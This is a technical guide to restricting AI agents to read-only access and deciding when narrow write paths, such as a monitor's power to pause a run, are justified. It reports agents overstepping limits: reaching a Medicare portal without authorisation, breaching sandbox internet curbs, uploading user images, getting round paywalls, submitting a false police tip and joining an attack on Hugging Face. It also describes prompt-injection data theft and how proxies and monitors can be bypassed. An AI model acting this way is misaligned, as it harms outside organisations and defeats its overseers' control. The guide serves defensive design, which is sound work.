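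A read-only role doesn't remove any of the three. It limits the third, external communication, by blocking uploads and posts, but fetching a page is also external communication.

A research agent that reads only the public web meets two of Willison's three conditions. It reads untrusted pages and contacts outside servers, but the only private data it has is the user's question. That question can be sensitive, as in the takeover example, but an attacker can't get much else. If the user connects an email account or a folder of internal documents, the agent meets all three conditions, even though all its permissions are read-only.

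A monitoring agent usually has a different pair, because its logs hold both private data and text from strangers. If it can contact only a few internal services and delivers its report inside the company, an attacker has no obvious way to get the data out. If the model is hosted, its provider also receives the logs, but the company chose that provider, and an attacker can't normally see what it receives. Letting the agent look up unfamiliar error messages on the web would complete the trifecta, even though most engineers would think it a harmless improvement.

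One example from 2025 is a flaw that researchers at the security firm Radware found in Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, attackers could have used it to steal sensitive data from personal or company Gmail accounts. Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, said that victims would not have needed to click on anything and that a company would not have known the information was leaving. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September 2025, and the researchers saw no sign that attackers had used it.

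The agent had access to both private email and the web, which a user could reasonably want for research. The case is evidence that this combination was exploitable in a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data. It also involves a single flaw from a year ago that the product's maker has since fixed, so it is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could do the same to a current agent. But the fix addressed only one way of exploiting the combination, and an operator who connects an inbox to a web-reading agent still has to manage all three conditions.

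The trifecta is a test for theft by an attacker, but agents have also disclosed data when no attacker was known to be involved. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a 2026 Turkish news report, describes how agents in OpenAI's research environment uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. OpenAI said this happened without its knowledge or permission. It had already anonymised the images, so it could not identify the users to notify them. A working read-only role would have blocked these uploads. Two of Willison's conditions are still useful here, because the images could not have leaked if the agents had lacked either access to them or a way to reach an outside site.

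### Reading without authorisation

An agent can also do harm by reading something it has no right to read, even if it changes nothing and discloses no private data. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. Mediafax reports that it gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. The Australian authorities said that the agent did not access any individual's personal data, and that the portal does not handle medical records or payments to individuals.

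The harm was therefore limited, but the type of task is a concern because researching spending on medicines is ordinary work for a research agent, and a read-only role allows an agent to collect information. OpenAI has since notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got round security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Some of the agents had reached information meant for internal use or got past subscriptions and other access barriers.

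"Read-only" describes what an agent may do with data, but not which data it may read. An operator has to decide both, because least privilege applies to reading as much as to writing. Inside a company this is fairly easy, because each service can check the agent's credential before returning a file. On the public web, the operator doesn't control the servers, and a server may return a file that its owner never meant to publish. The agent then has to judge whether it is allowed to read a file it can access. A login page or a paywall is a clear sign that it should stop and ask. An unprotected file that looks internal is harder to judge, and even a careful person might open it before realising it wasn't meant to be public.

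Unauthorised reading is also harder for a site's owner to notice than an unwanted edit. DseWiki's moderator could see that pages had changed and was deleting them within weeks. A file looks the same after somebody has read it, and the only trace may be a line in a log. OpenAI found the Medicare access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' activity. It told the Australian government 30 days later.

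## How read-only access is enforced

An operator can block an agent's request in four places before a server acts on it: the agent's tool list, the edge of its network, the egress proxy, and the service itself, which checks the credential. One such request is the monitoring agent's search of the payment service's log for "ERROR", which must be sent to AWS as a POST although it only reads data.

### The tools offered

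The search begins as a call to a tool, say `search_logs`, which takes a pattern and a time range. The operator can prevent the agent from uploading entries this way by not offering an upload tool. Codex lets an operator list the permitted tools by name for each connected server, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. It can also block tools that their makers have labelled destructive, though this works only if the labels are accurate. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that a tool marked as both read-only and destructive always needs approval.

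A tool list doesn't control what a tool does after the agent calls it. For example, `search_logs` might save every search in the company's account. The list also stops restricting the agent's requests once it includes a general tool, such as a command line or Python with network access, because the agent can then write its own.

An agent's permission settings may not cover its tools. Codex's permission profiles, which combine file and network rules, apply to commands that run on the user's machine. Connected apps, Model Context Protocol servers and the browser have separate controls, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, so selecting the read-only profile does not restrict a connected ticket tracker.

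### The network boundary

The request then has to leave the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's programs run. Most programs find a proxy by reading environment variables, but a script the agent writes can ignore these settings, so the operator has to enforce the boundary outside the sandbox.

simedw, in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, describes how one company does this. Each run gets its own firewall rules, which accept traffic to a single destination, the proxy's address and port. An earlier version used a container network with no direct route to the internet, but it left several gaps, including name lookups, services on the host machine, and IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. The firewall now drops name lookups, because a lookup can carry data out, and the proxy does them instead. The company also limits each run's connections and bandwidth, which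 would help to prevent the kind of burden Wikimedia reported.

The boundary stops any program from connecting directly to an outside server, but a firewall doesn't normally inspect what a connection is for, so if it permits a company's server, it permits every operation there. For example, NVIDIA documents a very loose preset for OpenShell, its software for running agents in a sandbox. The preset permits any host on the two usual web ports if the host's address is in an allowed range, and it doesn't restrict the request's method, path or body.

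The boundary fails if the agent can reach another machine that has its own internet connection. The firewall treats traffic to that machine as internal, so an operator has to look for such machines separately.

### The egress proxy

The proxy first identifies which agent sent the log search. In simedw's system, each run has a short-lived token that the proxy uses to determine which sites and models that run may use. The proxy then looks up the server's address. If the address is private, the proxy refuses it; otherwise, it connects to the exact address it checked. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI warns that the check can't fully prevent a site's name from pointing to a different address a moment later, and recommends additional controls lower in the network where that is a concern.

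The proxy then checks the method and path. These don't distinguish the log search from an upload, so the proxy also has to check the header that names the operation.

OpenAI's `openai/codex` repository documents a proxy that can enforce read-only access. According to *codex-network-proxy*, the proxy's rules can match on a request's method, path, query and headers, but not yet on its body. The feature may still be in development. The proxy in simedw's system can also inspect bodies, and can block writes to private code repositories while allowing reads from public ones.

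A proxy can't check what the server will do with a request, so a GET that deletes something looks like any other GET. The proxy also can't prevent data from leaving through a permitted site.

Proxies often fail because people make the rules too loose. NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package built on OpenShell, blocks unlisted destinations by default and asks the operator about each one, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. A busy operator may approve a site without checking whether it accepts edits. Codex's proxy lets a developer extend command approvals to network requests. If a user has approved a download command for the session, the proxy can automatically allow that command's requests to sites that aren't on the allowlist, unless the operator has explicitly denied them.

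### Why the proxy has to decrypt traffic

Most web traffic uses HTTPS. When a program opens an HTTPS connection through a proxy, it first sends the server's name and port in a CONNECT request, then encrypts everything else, including the method, path, headers and body. A proxy that passes the connection along without decrypting it can enforce a list of destinations but can't distinguish a GET from a DELETE.

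To check the rest, the proxy has to stand in for the server:

1. It creates a certificate for the site and signs it with its own certificate authority, which the operator has told the sandbox to trust.
2. The agent's program accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks the method, path and headers.
4. If the request passes, the proxy sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

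The proxy reduces privacy because it handles everything in plain text, including search terms, internal documents and the customers' email addresses in the payment logs. Anyone who breaks into the proxy can read them. Anyone who copies the certificate authority's private key could also impersonate any site to the agent's programs, so the operator should make sure only the sandbox trusts that authority.

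Codex's audit records include the server, method and decision, but intentionally omit the full address. This protects a user's search terms, but it also removes much of what an investigator would need to work out what an agent had disclosed. One compromise would be to keep full addresses for a few weeks and let only a small number of people read them.

Decryption also takes maintenance. simedw lists five separate certificate settings for different languages and tools, and missing one causes errors in some program. Turning off certificate checking is a tempting fix that agents readily find and may copy into the code they write. Some programs accept only a particular certificate and may reject the proxy's however carefully the operator sets it up. Exempting a site from decryption solves that, but then the proxy can't check the methods of requests to that site.

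### The credential

The log search finally reaches AWS, which checks whether the credential permits the operation. If the credential is read-only, AWS allows the search and refuses an upload, whichever tool or program sent it. This makes the credential the strongest of the four controls for a monitoring agent.

Limiting credentials does much less for a research agent on the public web. DseWiki let anyone edit, so there was no credential to limit. Even inside a company, a credential may allow more than its name suggests, as with Kubernetes's "get" permission, or the agent may find a second credential. For example, cloud machines often have an internal address where programs can collect temporary keys, and an operator should block the agent from reaching it.

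Some operators keep the credential away from the agent. simedw gives the agent a placeholder key, and the proxy replaces it with the real one as the request leaves. The agent can't copy the real key, but every request the proxy accepts still carries that key's full permissions. Replacing the key isn't enough for AWS, where requests carry a signature calculated from the secret, so the proxy would have to sign each request itself.

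The table shows what would happen to five requests if the operator set up all four controls, with a proxy that permits only GET on websites and only the search operation on the log server.

| Request | Tool list | Network boundary | Egress proxy | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log search through `search_logs` | Allows | Allows, through the proxy | Allows | Allows |
| Log upload from a script the agent wrote | Not involved | Allows, through the proxy | Refuses | Would refuse |
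| POST to a public wiki on the allowlist | Not involved | Allows, through the proxy | Refuses | None needed |
| Direct connection to an outside server | Not involved | Refuses | Not reached | Not reached |
| GET that deletes a page on a public wiki on the allowlist | Allows | Allows, through the proxy | Allows | None needed |

Nothing stops the last request. The operator can only remove the site from the allowlist or have the agent read a stored copy instead.

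### Settings in Codex and OpenShell

In Codex's cloud version, the operator turns internet access on or off for each environment. When it is on, the operator chooses one of three starting points for the allowlist: none, common dependencies, or all domains. The operator can add domains to the first two. A separate setting can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The common-dependencies list has about 70 domains, including google.com and azure.com, so it is much too broad for most research tasks. OpenAI also updates the list, so the permitted sites can change without a decision by the operator. Before the agent starts, Codex cloud removes any secrets the operator has configured.

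On a user's own machine, network access and the proxy are separate settings. Turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. With the proxy on, the main settings are:

- **Domains.** `*.example.com` permits subdomains such as docs.example.com, and `**.example.com` also permits example.com itself. A "deny" rule always overrides an "allow" rule, and an empty allowlist blocks everything.
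- **Mode.** "Full" is the default. "Limited", which OpenAI intends for read-only access, permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. It blocks HTTPS unless the operator has turned on decryption, and it blocks SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol.
- **Administrator rules.** An administrator can fix the list of permitted domains so that users' additions have no effect.

OpenAI publishes a sample profile described as read-only with a network allowlist, but only the files are read-only. The profile permits one domain and doesn't set the mode, so commands may still send a POST to that domain. OpenAI's reference allows a lone `*` as permission for every public site, whereas the repository's documentation does not allow it, so an operator should test the installed version.

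OpenShell also checks which program is making the request. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes policy blocks that each contain a list of destinations and a list of programs. A connection must match a destination and a program in the same block, or OpenShell denies it. If the operator marks a destination as `protocol: rest`, the proxy decrypts each request and checks its method and path. Without that mark, the proxy lets traffic to the destination through uninspected, whereas Codex's limited mode would block it.

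NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me restrict a specific agent binary to read-only* recommends giving a named program read-only access by permitting GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. The operator could then let a small log client contact a server but refuse a script the same connection. This works best with programs that do one thing, because if the named program is Python, every script the agent runs with it gets the same access.

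OpenShell also has an audit setting that records forbidden requests but lets them through, so an operator who uses it for testing has to remember to switch to "enforce" afterwards. NVIDIA notes that network rules, unlike file rules, can change while the agent is running, so the agent must have no way to change its own policy.

### Two sample policies

These samples use a general notation that an operator would have to translate into a product's own settings. Both assume the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox. If it runs inside, each policy also needs an entry for the model's provider.

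The research agent reads public technical documentation and has no private files:

```yaml
role: research
tools: [search_offline_copy, fetch_page, run_python]
network: proxy only
decrypt: yes
allow:
  - host: docs.python.org
    methods: [GET, HEAD]
  - host: www.rfc-editor.org
    methods: [GET, HEAD]
    paths: [/rfc/*]
credential: none
limits:
  requests_per_task: 50
  characters_after_host: 200
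on_failure: refuse
```

The limits match the earlier calculation, so the agent could disclose at most about 7,500 bytes per task through the text of its addresses.

The monitoring agent searches one service's logs:

```yaml
role: payment-monitor
tools: [search_logs]
network: proxy only
decrypt: yes
allow:
  - host: logs.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com
    program: /opt/monitor/log-client
    methods: [POST]
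    operations: [FilterLogEvents]   # from the request header
credential: read payment-service logs only; proxy signs requests
on_failure: refuse and alert an engineer
```

The monitoring policy permits POST, which the research policy forbids, but the monitoring agent can change less than the research agent. It can reach only one server, and both the proxy and AWS would reject an upload. AWS's ready-made read-only role would also work, but it gives access to all the logs in the account, and this agent needs only the payment service's.

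### Reading without general web access

Many agents don't need to send requests to outside sites. An operator can give them a read-only view of a database, a tool that fetches pages for them, or an offline copy.

An administrator can enforce read-only access to a database with a read-only role or a replica. A read-only role lets the agent select rows from certain tables, and the database rejects its attempts to insert, update or delete. Stored functions are the usual weakness. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, any user can run most functions by default, and some functions write with their owner's permissions. A replica is a second server that continuously copies the main database. In PostgreSQL, it rejects every write, even one inside a function, but it requires running another server, and its data may be a few seconds old. A replica also contains everything in the main database, so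 the agent still needs a role that limits which tables it can read.

With a fetch tool, the agent supplies an address and another service retrieves the page and returns the text, so the sandbox can stay offline. The service's developer can restrict it to GET requests with no body and no headers chosen by the agent. But the address can still carry data out, and a badly built site can perform an action in response to a GET. The service may also be able to reach internal systems that the agent can't, so it should refuse private addresses.

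To make an offline copy, a crawler visits sites in advance and stores the text of each page with its address and date. An indexing program then lists which pages contain which words, or builds a numerical summary of each passage for finding similar ones. When the agent searches, the service uses the index to find matches and returns the stored text. No request goes to the original site, so a search can't edit a page there or show the site's owner what the agent is looking for.

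Whoever runs the index still receives the search terms. Codex uses cached search, which queries an index that OpenAI maintains, unless the user switches to live search or gives Codex full access. An administrator can permit only cached search, and OpenAI says this restriction applies even in full-access sessions. To keep its search terms from an outside provider, a company would have to build its own index, which is practical for a few thousand pages of documentation but not for the whole web.

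How the service handles missing pages matters most. If it fetches them live, the agent is no longer working only from an offline copy. Even adding a missing page's address to the crawler's list can send data out later, because the agent may have put private text in the address. A person should review such additions.

A restricted role on a replica is the best of these options for internal records. An offline copy is the safest way to read public pages when data a few weeks old is good enough. A fetch tool is most useful for recent pages, but it needs the same checks as an egress proxy.

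### Testing the role

An operator can find out what the agent can do only by testing it, because the settings show only what the operator intended. The tests should use the operator's own servers, so that a failed test doesn't change somebody else's data.

To test the restrictions, the operator should use two servers, one on the allowlist and one off it. The allowlisted server should contain a few records that requests can edit or delete. The operator saves a copy of the records, then sends each type of request from inside the sandbox, using the agent's own programs and credential. Codex has a command for running other programs in its sandbox, and its proxy's error messages include the reason for a refusal, such as the method or the allowlist.

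The operator should then check the servers, because an error inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing arrived. OpenAI's alerts treated such errors as proof in September. The records on the permitted server should match the saved copy, and the other server should have received no requests. If the operator also controls the name server for that site's domain, they can check its log for lookups that escaped the sandbox. The operator should also confirm that a permitted read from the sandbox succeeds, as does an edit made from outside it with full permission. Otherwise, they might mistake a broken test server for a working restriction.

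Running the agent on realistic tasks also helps, since it may try something nobody thought to test. If none of 300 independent runs changes anything, then fewer than 1% of runs on similar tasks would probably make a change, because a 1% rate would produce 300 runs without a change only about 5% of the time. The figure doesn't apply to different tasks or to a newer model.

The operator also needs a list of every supporting service that the agent can reach and that has an outside connection. For a typical agent, this could include:

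- the model's provider and any search or fetch tool;
- servers that connect the agent to other tools;
- mirrors from which it installs software;
- the proxy, the name server and the store of credentials;
- services that collect logs and usage statistics.

For each outbound connection, the operator should find out whether the agent can influence what is sent and where. Usage statistics are easy to overlook. For example, Codex sends metrics to Statsig, an analytics service, by default. OpenShell sends model requests through a separate route that its ordinary network policy doesn't cover.

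Finally, the operator should check that access is blocked when each part fails, by stopping the proxy, letting the credential expire, making name lookups fail and loading an invalid policy. In simedw's design, the sandbox can't reach any destination when the proxy is stopped. Codex blocks a site if the lookup fails, and on a Mac it refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the selected policy.

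A monitoring agent that loses access will stop reporting faults, and an engineer may assume there are none. A separate program should alert someone if the agent hasn't reported for, say, ten minutes.

The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the model, tools or policy. Records of blocked requests are useful between tests, but they can lead to looser rules. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* shows that the company's tool for running agents lists the domains its firewall blocked and suggests which group of sites to add to the allowlist. A blocked request may mean that the allowlist is missing a site or that the agent tried to do something outside its task, so the operator should find out which before adding the site.

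## When a specific write path is justified

An operator who starts from a read-only role will sooner or later meet a task that seems to need a write. A write path is justified if it meets five conditions:

1. The task fails without the write.
2. No person, and no component that works without the agent, can make the write in time.
3. The operator can name the destination and the operation in advance.
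4. The worst outcome is bounded, and preferably reversible.
5. Someone other than the agent approves the exception and answers for it.

A write path has to meet all five criteria. For example, a write can be urgent and necessary but still have no limit on the damage it could do.

### The argument for each condition

A write should be allowed only if the task can't succeed without it. Otherwise the operator accepts a risk for no benefit. The operator has to judge whether the write is needed, because agents are poor judges of when to give up. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, quotes Anthropic as attributing most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Sometimes the operator can change the task so that it doesn't need the write. Engadget's *Anthropic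 says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that, after its review, Anthropic moved some evaluations to offline versions and rebuilt others so that they don't reach live websites. This condition does rule out some harmless conveniences, such as letting a research agent mark wiki pages as out of date. The agent can instead list the pages in its report for the wiki's staff to mark.

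A person can make most of the writes an agent might ask for, so speed matters when deciding whether to let the agent make them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies check the agents they use internally. A second model reviews transcripts after the agent has acted, then people judge what it flagged and decide how to respond. This process is fast enough if harm builds up over days, but not if an agent can do serious damage in an hour. Writing about one of its own incidents, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". An operator should measure how long its staff take to act before concluding they are too slow. GovAI recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection, but the time from detection to action matters just as much here.

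The same condition covers ordinary software. If a program can make the write by following a simple rule, such as "restart after three failed health checks", and the agent doesn't trigger that program, nobody needs to trust an agent with the write.

If the operator can't name the destination and operation in advance, only the agent's judgement limits what it writes. Both must be specific. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The company may permit payments to that vendor, and the amount may be under the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. "Pay this vendor up to 1,000 dollars" would be too broad, whereas "pay an invoice that matches an approved purchase order" would exclude the renewal. If an agent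 may fill in whatever forms it comes across, like the one that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the operator can't name its destinations and operations in advance.

To judge the worst outcome, the operator should assume that the agent is mistaken or that an attacker controls it. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If a monitoring agent can open ten tickets an hour, the tickets trigger nothing automatic, and nobody looks at them for 12 hours overnight, the worst outcome is 120 bad tickets. Without the hourly limit, the operator couldn't calculate that maximum. Reversible writes are preferable but not required, because some acceptable writes can't be undone, such as an alert that wakes an engineer at 3 am for nothing. A company can accept the risk of 120 bad tickets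 in its own tracker, but it can't accept that risk on behalf of another organisation.

An agent can't be held accountable for a write, because it can't pay compensation or lose its job. It can't usefully approve its own request either, since an injected instruction that made it request a write could also make it approve one. Another agent is a doubtful substitute for a human approver. Parisel points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, so anyone who can influence that agent gains some of its authority.

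Being accountable for a write includes telling the people it affected. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, US officials said on 9 October 2026 that they now require AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. Approval is also worth little if the approver doesn't look at the request. Whether they do depends partly on how the operator arranges approvals and when they expire.

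### A monitor's power to stop what it watches

The strongest case for a write path is letting a monitoring agent pause the agent it watches. OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, shows how much time such a path could save. OpenAI reported five days later that the agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing stronger safeguards in August.

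OpenAI's monitoring system detected the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began investigating three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, staff had expected an automatic stop, and when none came they were unsure whether the system was meant to halt the run. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, or roughly 168 minutes after the agent first reached the chatbot. A working automatic stop could have ended the run at around minute 15.

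People can act faster than this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, describes a rule for the company's highest-priority alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert had that priority, following the rule would have ended the run about two hours sooner. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, stopped a set of evaluations and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also appears to have believed it already had an automatic stop, so the incident is evidence that a stop path can fail and that people may hesitate because they are relying on it.

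The harm in September was small. The agent sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some of its earlier ones. But in July, hundreds of its agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A delay of two and a half hours in an attack like that could be very harmful.

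A pause meets the other four conditions too. Monitoring is meant to limit harm, so a monitor fails at its task if it raises an alert and the run continues for hours. The operator can name the job scheduler as the destination and "pause this run" as the operation. At worst, the monitor pauses every run it watches for no reason, and staff have to resume them. A manager can approve the path before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's guide similarly limits automated responses to well-bounded containment approved in advance, and leaves ambiguous incidents to people. A monitoring agent should not have the power to do what OpenAI did after the September incident, when it halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

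Pausing a run may not stop everything it has started. The guide warns that ending a task might not cancel an access token that another service already holds, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The monitor should therefore also alert someone who can revoke the run's credentials.

### When a stop path pays for itself

A monitor with a stop path will sometimes halt a run that has done nothing wrong. The path is worth having if

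*t* × *s* × *h* > *f* × *c*,

where *t* is the number of true incidents a month, *s* is the hours saved in each, *h* is the harm per hour, *f* is the number of false stops a month and *c* is the cost of each false stop.

Suppose the monitor makes 20 false stops a month, and each costs 400 dollars in idle machines (two hours at 200 dollars an hour) and 100 dollars of an engineer's time. The false stops then cost 10,000 dollars a month. If there is also one true incident a month, and the monitor stops it 2.5 hours sooner than staff would, the write path pays for itself when the harm exceeds 10,000 ÷ 2.5 = 4,000 dollars an hour. The 2.5 hours comes from the September incident, and the other figures are illustrative.

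That assumes the monitor pauses the run. If it deletes the run, each false stop forces staff to start again, which costs perhaps 10,000 dollars. Twenty false stops then cost 200,000 dollars, and the harm has to exceed 80,000 dollars an hour to justify the write path. The table shows the same threshold for staff who act faster. AISI took roughly one hour, and OpenAI's rule allows half an hour.

| What the monitor does | 2.5 hours saved | 1 hour saved | 0.5 hours saved |
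|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses the run (500 dollars per false stop) | 4,000 dollars an hour | 10,000 dollars an hour | 20,000 dollars an hour |
| Deletes the run (10,000 dollars per false stop) | 80,000 dollars an hour | 200,000 dollars an hour | 400,000 dollars an hour |

A stop path is less valuable when staff respond faster or incidents are rarer. With one true incident a year and the same rate of false stops, the harm would have to exceed $48,000 an hour to justify a pause that saves 2.5 hours.

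An operator can also work out how likely an alert has to be true before the monitor acts on it. The minimum probability is

*c* ÷ (*c* + *s* × *h*).

If the harm is 10,000 dollars an hour and the monitor saves 2.5 hours, the threshold is about 2% for a pause and 29% for a deletion. In the example, one alert in 21 (just under 5%) is true, so the monitor should pause runs but not delete them. A low threshold is useful because monitors misjudge severity. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other cases like the September one, and that its monitoring system had not flagged all of them at the expected severity. A stop triggered only by alerts of the highest severity could have missed some of these cases.

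The calculation leaves out the computing power the monitor uses, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used to run the models it monitors. The monitor uses this computing power whether or not it can stop anything. The calculation also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If an agent does most of its damage in the first few minutes, stopping it at minute 15 prevents much less harm, and the operator would do better to improve detection.

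### Seven cases

The table gives a verdict on pausing a run and on six other requests that an operator might face.

| Request | Verdict | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search through an API that accepts only POST | Allow, as a read | The operator can name the operation |
| Send an alert to a fixed queue | Allow | The worst outcome is bounded |
| Pause a run | Allow | People may not act in time |
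| Restart a service | Usually refuse | Ordinary software can do it in time |
| Log in to a source | Allow, with an account a person has set up | A person has to accept the terms |
| Submit a public-records request | Refuse, but let the agent draft it | A person can send it in time |
| Post a question on a public forum | Refuse, but let the agent draft it | The worst outcome isn't bounded |

A search sent by POST, like the log search described earlier, is effectively a read, and the operator can permit that one operation. The body of a POST can hold far more text than a web address, so it needs a length limit as well. If the service saves each search where other people can see it, the request is a write and has to pass the whole test.

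An alert to a fixed queue can't do much worse than waste somebody's time, as long as the operator limits the number of alerts and only people read them. The risk is harder to judge if another agent reads the queue. In Parisel's model, the distance between two different resources is

2^−(2*D* + 1),

multiplied by a factor of between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. *D* is the depth, counted from the top of the company, of the smallest unit that contains both resources. Suppose the queue belongs to the payment team, at depth 2. If the agent that reads the queue can read only that team's systems, the greatest distance is 1/32 before the sensitivity factor. If it can also read another division's systems, which share only the top level with the queue, the distance is 1/2, or 16 times as great. The monitor has the same permission in both cases, so whoever approves the path needs to know who reads the queue.

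An agent seldom needs permission to restart a service, because Kubernetes and similar systems can already restart a program that fails a health check. A restart can also destroy evidence of the fault and interrupt payments in progress. Allowing an agent to restart a service may be reasonable if no simple check can detect the fault and the service loses nothing when it restarts.

Logging in usually creates a session on the source's server, which is a small write. The account's terms matter more, so a person should open the account, and the agent can then use a read-only credential. Engadget reports that in one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 set out to get data for a statistics task from a state agency's website without paying the required fee. A person could have paid the fee or chosen another source. The operator should also check what else the account can open, because access to private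 data would complete the lethal trifecta for an agent that reads the web.

A public-records request asks a government body for documents under a freedom of information law. The answer often takes days or weeks, so the few minutes a person needs to check and send the agent's draft make no difference. WVTF's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia’s education department* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent three such requests, none of which the department fulfilled. The department asks for photo ID when it can't verify a requester, and says it will soon require ID for every request. It has received an influx of nonsensical or incomplete requests in recent months, and Anthropic has identified only three as its own, so its agents are at most part of the reason for the change. The new requirement will apply to everyone who requests a document, including people with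 good reasons not to identify themselves.

A research agent that is stuck on an obscure software fault might get an answer by asking on a forum. The operator can name the forum in advance but can't predict what the agent will write, how many strangers will spend time on it, or who will copy it elsewhere. Deleting the post wouldn't give back that time. A company's own forum is different if readers know that an agent is asking and the operator limits the number of posts, because the time spent is then the company's own.

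### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that draws on Willison's lethal trifecta. It says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

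An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Property [C] is broader than Willison's condition about external communication, because it also covers changes such as deleting a file.

The rule works well against theft. Meta gives the example of a spam email containing instructions for an email agent to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the agent reads only trusted senders, has no access to the inbox, or can't send a message until a person has checked it. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another. For example, a research agent could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal documents.

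For a monitor with a stop path, Meta's rule is stricter than the five conditions. An agent that reads a payment service's logs sees both private data and text from strangers, so under the rule it couldn't pause anything without supervision. Meta accepts that some background processes will be hard to fit into the rule because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, but it also allows other means of validation. For example, a separate program could check that each request is a pause and concerns a run the monitor is watching. An attacker who planted text in the logs might then cause a needless pause, but could not use the stop path for anything else.

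Meta's rule is too permissive for a research agent without private data. In one of its examples, Meta accepts a web research assistant that reads untrusted pages, fills out forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses, provided that the browser runs in a sandbox without saved sessions and the agent has little private information. A diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe". OpenAI's agents on DseWiki probably had such a pair, and the wiki's operator still had to clean up their edits. The agents read untrusted pages and could write to outside sites, and nothing published suggests that they had private data there.

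Meta lists spam, agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't solve, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. Under the five conditions, Meta's research assistant would not get general permission to fill out forms, because nobody could name the forms in advance.

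## How a write path is kept narrow

Once an operator has approved a write path, a separate component called an executor usually keeps the agent within it. The executor holds the write permission, while the agent keeps its read-only role and sends requests. The executor carries out a request only if it passes certain checks. Because the agent never has the write credential, it can only make requests, even if it is mistaken or misled.

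Zhou and Zhang describe a system of this kind, in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks the user's approval against a standard description of the operation, and executes only the operation that matches. Del Rosario and colleagues use "executor" more loosely, for anything that carries out the steps of a plan, which may be a language model. For a write path, the executor should be an ordinary program with fixed rules, because text in a request could mislead a model.

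### One pause, step by step

Suppose a company runs AI agents overnight as jobs in a scheduler, and labels the ones doing research "research-batch". A monitoring agent reads their transcripts and may pause any job in that class. At 02:14, it sees job 20418 contacting a site that has nothing to do with its task, and it sends the executor four fields:

```yaml
operation: pause
job: 20418
reason: unexpected_destination   # one of eight codes
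evidence: 88213                  # a log entry for this job
```

The executor identifies the sender from its credential, then checks the scheduler to confirm that the job is running and belongs to the research-batch class. The agent doesn't supply the class, so it can't misstate it. Jobs must not be able to change their own labels, or a misbehaving job could leave the class. The executor also checks that the log entry exists and concerns this job, and that the agent has paused fewer than 10 jobs in the past hour and fewer than 30 that day. It refuses the request if any check fails.

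This pause needs no approval of its own, because a manager has already approved this class of pauses. An eleventh pause within an hour needs the on-call engineer's approval. By then, either the monitor is malfunctioning or many jobs are misbehaving at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face, so the engineer needs a command that pauses the whole class of jobs. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the request lapses, because the job may have changed by then. The executor then alerts a second engineer.

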